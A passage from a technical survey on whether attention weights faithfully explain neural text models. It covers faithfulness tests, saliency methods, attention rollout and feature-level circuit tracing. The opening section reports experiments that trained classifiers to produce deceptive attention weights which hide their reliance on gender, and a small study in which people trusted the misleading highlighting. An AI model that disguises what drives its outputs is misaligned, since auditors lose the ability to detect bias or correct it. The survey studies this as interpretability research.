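The accuracy figures make the experiment convincing. Without pronouns, no model could identify gender with more than 73% accuracy, so a model that gets almost every case right must be using the pronouns, whatever its attention weights are. The penalty failed only in the film-review task, where the accuracy of the BiLSTM and the model with no encoder fell as the penalised attention weight fell.

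To find out how the models did this, Pruthi and colleagues also set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero. The BiLSTM still identified over 99% of genders correctly, because it had already copied the information into neighbouring vectors. The accuracy of the model with no encoder fell to about 50%, because it could not copy information and had instead made the pronouns' vectors much longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 100 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the original vector.

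Attention was harder to manipulate in translation without worsening the output. An ordinary recurrent translation model placed 20.6% of its attention weight on the source words that an alignment program had matched to each output word, and scored 24.4 BLEU. Cutting this weight to 7.0% lowered the score only to 23.7 BLEU, but cutting it to 1.1% lowered the score to 20.6 BLEU.

Three graduate students took part in a test of whether the attention weights would fool people. They saw 50 biographies from each of three models that predict occupation, with words highlighted according to the model's attention weights. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students said whether they thought gender had influenced each prediction, then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighting captured what influenced the model.

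| Source of the highlighting | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

The adversary tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word, and the students distrusted this explanation. The penalised model still highlighted words like "medicine", so the students found its explanation plausible and trusted it nearly as much as the original, though it completely hid the model's bias. The students' answers agreed almost perfectly, but three students are too few to estimate how often people would be deceived.

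The experiment shows that a model can be trained to produce deceptive attention weights. Ordinary training doesn't include the penalty used in the experiment, so the result doesn't show that ordinary attention weights are misleading. But an auditor who sees only the weights can't tell which kind of training produced them.

### Training the weights to be more faithful

If recurrent networks make attention unfaithful by spreading information between words, a natural remedy is to limit the spread. During training, Tutek and Šnajder penalised the squared distance between each word's original vector and its vector after the recurrent network. In another version, the network also had to predict randomly hidden words. The table shows F1 (0 to 100) on film reviews and how far it fell when they replaced the trained model's attention weights.

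| Training | F1 | Drop with equal weights | Drop with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Penalty on distance | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 |
| Predicting hidden words | 87.5 | 22.8 | 26.5 |

F1 fell by about one point, but the predictions depended far more on the attention weights. The remedy may not work as well in deeper networks. With three recurrent layers, making the weights equal caused a drop of only 7.6 points under the distance penalty, although results for the other method were erratic.

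Greater dependence on the weights is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The test doesn't measure whether the highlighted words caused the prediction. At one point, Tutek and Šnajder define faithful weights as those that fall on words a human reader would judge relevant, which is closer to a definition of plausibility.

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured the two properties separately. Their model judged how one person or thing in a sentence relates to another. Given a sentence saying that socialized medicine will hurt Medicare, for example, it judged whether "socialized medicine" is good or bad for "Medicare". Ordinary attention tended to give the most weight to "Medicare". The researchers trained the weights to match the words that human annotators had marked as the reason, here "hurt".

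To measure faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in order of attention weight, before reaching that word. On a corpus about benefit and harm, training on the annotations reduced the count from 8.5 to 2.0 for correct predictions. Accuracy at telling benefit from harm also rose, from 80.4% to 88.7%. As few as 100 annotated examples gave most of the gain in faithfulness.

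On a second corpus, about opinions in news articles, people preferred the trained weights in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But finding the most influential word took 17 checks on average, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the weight, compared with an expected 50% for random weights. The training had made the explanations more plausible, but they were still unfaithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect the annotations were the cause, because the marked phrases in this corpus were longer and included words the model didn't need.

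Other researchers judged their methods by agreement with established measures. Mohankumar and colleagues made the vectors for different words less alike, and Neely and colleagues report that this made the attention weights agree more closely with Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based measure. Since such measures often disagree with one another, closer agreement with one is weak evidence that the weights are more faithful.

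Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, instead deleted words from the text until the decision changed. Their method multiplies each word's vector by its attention weight and by a learned score for the word itself, which is the same in every context. They tested it with five encoders, including BERT, and the simplest version gave these average results:

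| Attention scoring | Ranking of the words | Share deleted, ordinary model | Share deleted, with word scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Weight | 44% | 39% |
| Small network | Weight × gradient | 32% | 17% |
| Dot product | Weight | 60% | 52% |
| Dot product | Weight × gradient | 41% | 21% |

Most of the improvement requires the gradient. This makes sense because the new word score also affects how much each word contributes, and the gradient accounts for that score while the attention weight alone does not. The plain weights became slightly less faithful by another test. Deleting only the word with the largest weight changed 8.4% of decisions in ordinary models that scored words with a small network, and 7.3% in the modified versions.

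BERT, the only transformer among the five encoders, did worst in the ordinary models. When Chrysostomou and Aletras deleted words in order of BERT's attention weights, they had to delete 59% of a text on average before the decision changed. With the word scores, they still had to delete 46%.

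## What attention weights leave out, and tests on language models

Chrysostomou and Aletras got much better rankings of words by importance when they multiplied attention weights by gradients. A head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight, so the weights alone leave out what the value vectors contribute.

### Removing one key

A head's output is o = Σ_j p_j v_j. To measure how much it depends on key j, we can set that key's weight to zero and rescale the others to sum to one. The new output is (o − p_j v_j)/(1 − p_j), so the output changes by

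p_j (o − v_j)/(1 − p_j)

The effect depends on the key's weight and on how far its value is from the output. The table shows the formula's results for the running example with two sets of values.

| Key removed | Weight | Change with values 10, 20, 30 | Change with values 10, 0, 37.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | +8.44 | 0 |
| Second | 0.245 | −1.86 | +3.24 |
| Third | 0.090 | −1.56 | −2.69 |

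If the three keys have values of 10, 20 and 30, removing a key with more weight changes the output more. If the values are instead 10, 0 and 37.2, the output is 10. Removing the first key then changes nothing, although it has two-thirds of the weight, because its value equals the output. Removing the third key, which has less than a seventh as much weight as the first, lowers the output to 7.31.

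Weight still matters a lot. The factor p_j/(1 − p_j) is about 1.99 for the first key and 0.099 for the third, so the third key has the larger effect only if its value is more than 20 times as far from the output as the first key's value is.

The values in a real head are vectors, and the rest of the network may be sensitive to changes in one direction but not another. To a first approximation, removing key j raises the training loss by p_j(u_j − ū)/(1 − p_j), where u_j is the key's usefulness in the earlier gradient formula, so gradients provide information that the attention weights don't contain.

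### The length of the value vectors

A simple improvement is to measure the length of each weighted value, p_j v_j, after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, did this for BERT on 992 extracts from Wikipedia. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives a lot of weight to the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be shortest where its weight is largest, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The marker therefore adds little to the output, like the attention sinks in later models.

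Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT thus reduces the influence of common words through their values, which a map of attention weights doesn't show.

The length of p_j v_j is the size of the change in the output if we delete the key's contribution and leave the other weights alone. This can differ from the effect of removing the key and rescaling the remaining weights. With values of 10, 0 and 37.2, for example, the weighted lengths are 6.65, 0 and 3.35. Removing the second key and rescaling still changes the output by 3.24, even though its weighted length is 0, because its weight goes to the other keys. The two measures can give opposite results for an attention sink, whose function may be to hold spare weight.

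### Different weights with the same output

Sometimes the weights can change without affecting the output. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, moving 0.05 of the weight from the second key to each of the others gives weights of 0.715, 0.145 and 0.140, but the output is still 14.2.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this freedom to change the weights without changing the output is normal in long texts. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 entries, so keeping the output fixed imposes at most 64 conditions on the weights, and making the weights sum to one adds another. A text of 128 tokens therefore leaves at least 63 independent directions in which the weights can change. Softmax weights are all positive, so they stay positive after a small enough step in any of these directions.

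Attention weights are called unidentifiable when the output doesn't determine them. Effective attention subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak at the separator marker. However, effective weights can be negative, and *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative whose weights remain probabilities.

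One objection is that the head may be unable to produce the alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts only alternatives that the head could compute from queries and keys. This restriction is reasonable for comparing possible heads. But later layers receive only the head's output, so weights that give the same output affect them in the same way.

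None of this contradicts the proof that softmax is the unique solution to the transport problem, because the scores can determine a single set of weights even when many other sets would lead to the same output.

### Mixing between layers

In a deep network, the vector at a word's position also contains information from other words. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover each original word from BERT's hidden vectors. The map usually succeeded, though less reliably in later layers. The original word typically remained the largest single contributor to its vector, but its share fell steadily with depth.

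In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout to account for the mixing of information between words across layers. For each layer, they average the attention weights over all heads, then average the result with an identity matrix to represent the residual connection. Multiplying the matrices from all layers gives the total weight on each input word.

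Suppose the second of two words gives the first word a weight of 0.9 in layer 1 and attends only to itself in layer 2. Judging by the layer 2 weights alone, the first word seems irrelevant. Rollout averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, which reduces the first word's share in layer 1 to 0.45. Layer 2 leaves that share unchanged, so the first word receives 45% of the total.

Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds how much could flow from each input word. They tested both methods on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. To measure importance independently, they replaced each word with an "unknown" token and recorded the change in the prediction. The table gives rank correlations with this measure.

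| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow are far better than the last layer's weights, but hardly better than the weights in layer 1, where little mixing has happened yet. The improvement also didn't carry over to DistilBERT, where the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

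Rollout doesn't take into account the value vectors, the feed-forward networks or the prediction. Abnar and Zuidema also warned that a causal mask would bias it towards early tokens. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder model and tested how well it located the answers to questions in a text. Rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to each token and measures the change in the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but describes it as a summary of how attention spreads information, not of how the token vectors change.

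### Evidence for and against a prediction

Attention weights are never negative, so a token that counts against a prediction can also get a large weight. If a review calls the service good but the food horrible, "good" may get a large weight even though it makes a negative prediction less likely. In the removal formula, the direction of the effect depends on o − v_j and the rest of the network.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They removed or masked the word or image region that an explanation ranked highest, then checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the explanation implied. The table shows how often confidence moved the other way.

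| Explanation | Reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The size of the gradient has no sign, yet using it alone also reduces the errors, probably because it selects words with larger and clearer effects. The missing sign is therefore only part of the problem. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors doesn't supply a sign either, and Liu and colleagues found that this measure did about as badly as the weights alone.

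### The case for saliency methods

If gradients improve attention so much, the weights may be unnecessary. Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that a developer who wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose.

The simplest methods use the gradient of the output with respect to each input. Suppose a model's output is 3a + 100b, with a = 2 and b = 0. The output is most sensitive to b, but b contributes nothing to it. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 6 for a and 0 for b.

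Gradients can also vanish when an input has already had its full effect. If the output equals x up to a maximum of 1, the gradient at x = 5 is zero. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, here 0, to the actual input. The average is 0.2, and multiplying it by 5 gives the correct contribution of 1. Other saliency methods delete words or pass the output's relevance backwards through the network.

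Bastings and Filippova argue mainly that saliency methods, such as gradients, usually cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point within it. Attention weights are little more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. It is also odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients directly.

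They acknowledge that deleting words can produce unnatural inputs, that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of important words is a very limited explanation. They also consider the role of attention a legitimate research question.

The argument for saliency methods is strong in principle, but their accuracy has to be tested too. The best reply to the argument is that Neely and colleagues found that these methods disagree with one another, so it is unclear which one to choose. They also cite evidence that two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, tend to rank a word that contributes nothing as the most important.

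### Attribution tests on Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran such a test on the decoder language models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They randomly erased input tokens, using each method's importance scores to set the probabilities. To measure sufficiency, they tended to keep high-scoring tokens and checked how well the model's predictions were preserved. To measure comprehensiveness, they tended to erase those tokens and checked how much the predictions changed.

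An earlier version of these tests favoured methods with high average scores, because such methods kept more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and attention kept 17. Huang and Chan therefore adjusted the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. The table gives averages over five datasets, and higher numbers are better. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with the similarity of queries and keys.

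| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.365 | 0.499 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.454 | 0.520 |

Attention clearly beats random scores on sufficiency and comes close to the gradient method. On comprehensiveness it seems no better than random scores, but the Llama average depends heavily on one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Comprehensiveness scores on that dataset range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other datasets are all below 0.82. Without that dataset, attention averages 0.567, random scores 0.502, input × gradient 0.549 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. On Mistral, attention is about level with random scores whether or not the dataset is included.

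The benchmark therefore only weakly supports the view that saliency methods are better in practice. The tests also erase tokens by setting their vectors to zero, which gives the model inputs unlike ordinary text.

### Redirecting attention

Researchers can also change where a language model attends and see whether its behaviour changes. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether more attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation would help models use earlier text. They added a constant of up to 2 to the scaled scores of these function tokens in every head. In the transport problem, this amounts to changing the prior over the keys.

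They report that the largest constant raised the average attention to function tokens by 16–24%. This is a relative increase in small weights, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. The results varied:

| Model | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones |
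| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 points worse, from only two runs |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but largely does not determine it. Their experiment is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They checked the increase in attention only for tokens five places back, while many of the null results concern longer distances. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", a term they use for both attention and predictions, so it is unclear which behaviour changed.

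The increase is also suspiciously small. Adding 2 to a scaled score multiplies a token's weight relative to the others by about 7.4. In a single head, that would produce a rise of 16–24% only if function tokens already had about 80% of the weight. The starting value for OPT matches the paper's average for all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may not have isolated function tokens.

In a separate test, the models read four facts about people with invented names and had to rank the right name above the other three. When the relevant fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention falls less steeply with distance in OPT, so its higher score is what one would expect from the attention weights, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite.

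A comparison within each model fits their conclusion better. As the distance increased from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's success rate rose from 36.0% to 84.0%, although its average attention fell. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts, so this comparison is also confounded.

They apply their conclusion to software that saves memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention. Discarding a token means removing a key, so the formula gives the immediate effect. This effect is usually small when the token's weight is very small, but a later query might have given the discarded token a large weight.

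### Attention maps that look meaningful

Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, set out to find relations such as "a Labradoodle is a dog" in attention maps. They shuffled token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. This is a useful warning that an attention map can look plausible without reflecting how the model works. But they don't report a measure of how structured the maps looked, so their result doesn't show how often people would be misled.

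They also report that by the middle layers, a token's vector no longer points in nearly the same direction as its original vector, and they take this as evidence that later vectors no longer correspond to individual words. Brunner and colleagues' experiment is a better test of that claim, because a network could rotate every vector by 90 degrees without losing any information about the words, and a trained linear map would still recover the words.

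### Where a head looks and what it copies

Researchers who study circuits, the connected parts of a network that together perform a task, use attention weights as one step in a longer explanation. They trace which positions a head attends to, what it copies from them, and which later parts of the network use the copied information. Elhage and colleagues found an example in small transformers with only attention layers. One head copies information about each token to the next position. A later head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token, then copies the token there. This lets the model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

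The attention weights of an induction head show which earlier position it attends to. Its value and output matrices show that it copies the token at that position. Researchers can intervene on either part to test whether the model's prediction depends on it.

An attention head can attend to a token because of one property and copy information about another. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for rules that use the same property for both, but acknowledges that the properties that matter most for copying may not be the ones that determine the attention score.

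A single head may also be too small a unit to explain. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained to track several independent hidden variables. The correct updates constrain only the heads' combined contribution, so individual heads don't need to correspond to individual variables. A network could therefore perform Bayesian inference without having any one head whose weights are the posterior for one variable.

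### Why a head attends where it does

Researchers explain an attention score by breaking up the two token vectors that produce it. They use a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites each token vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are active only in texts that share something recognisable, such as a person's title.

The score is a dot product, so it splits into one term for each pair of features. If a query is 2a + b and a key is 3c + d, the score is

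6 a·c + 2 a·d + 3 b·c + b·d

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives this decomposition for a general head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads match a first-name feature with a title feature on "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads search for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular, and copy "Sally".

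To test this account, the researchers removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally" in 3–10% of the heads, without changing what those heads would copy. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is much better evidence than a large attention weight, because it identifies a cause of the weight and shows that the prediction depends on that cause.

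They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention weights in all the others. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when an earlier one stops attending. Removing a key in one head can therefore have little effect on the prediction even if that head normally contributes to it.

In another example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Several heads attend to the right option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. The researchers tested this mechanism by suppressing the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one, and they report that the results confirmed it. An attention map would have shown only that the heads attended to the right option, not how the model identified it.

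Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a feature at one position and a feature at another. Each contribution is the product of the two features' strengths, the attention weight, and a measure of how well the head's value and output matrices turn one feature into the other. A large attention weight therefore has no effect on the link if the head doesn't copy the relevant feature.

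Other recent papers also trace what causes heads to attend where they do. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) studies which features of queries and keys interact. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* identifies simple signals that earlier parts of a network write into tokens and that provably affect where a head attends. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces how a few heads carry information about "large" to a later position and turn it into "small". Kamath and colleagues found a similar mechanism for opposites in Claude. When they suppressed its "opposite" features, the model predicted synonyms.

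### What the variational reading adds

Kamath and colleagues note that their method explains scores but not the competition between positions. The softmax formula describes this competition exactly, since

log(p_j/p_l) = (s_j − s_l)/τ

The decomposition into features therefore also explains why a head prefers one key to another. We can subtract one score's terms from the other's and see which features account for the difference. This comparison needs only the softmax formula, though, not the proof that the formula solves an optimisation problem.

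The optimisation problem gives the weights a precise meaning as a measure of influence. Removing key j lowers φ, the best value of the head's objective, by −τ log(1 − p_j), which depends only on the key's weight p_j and the temperature τ. Ranking keys by weight therefore also ranks them by their effect on φ. In the running example, removing each of the three keys lowers φ by 1.094, 0.281 and 0.094 respectively.

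But the next layer receives o, not φ. With values of 10, 0 and 37.2, the first key has by far the largest effect on φ and no effect on o. The variational theorem explains only why these weights follow from these scores. The work on features investigates where the scores come from. Explaining the prediction also requires the value vectors and the rest of the network.

The energy derivations come closer to linking φ with the output, because they make a head's output proportional to the gradient of φ with respect to the token. Even in such a layer, a key could have a large effect on φ and no effect on that gradient.
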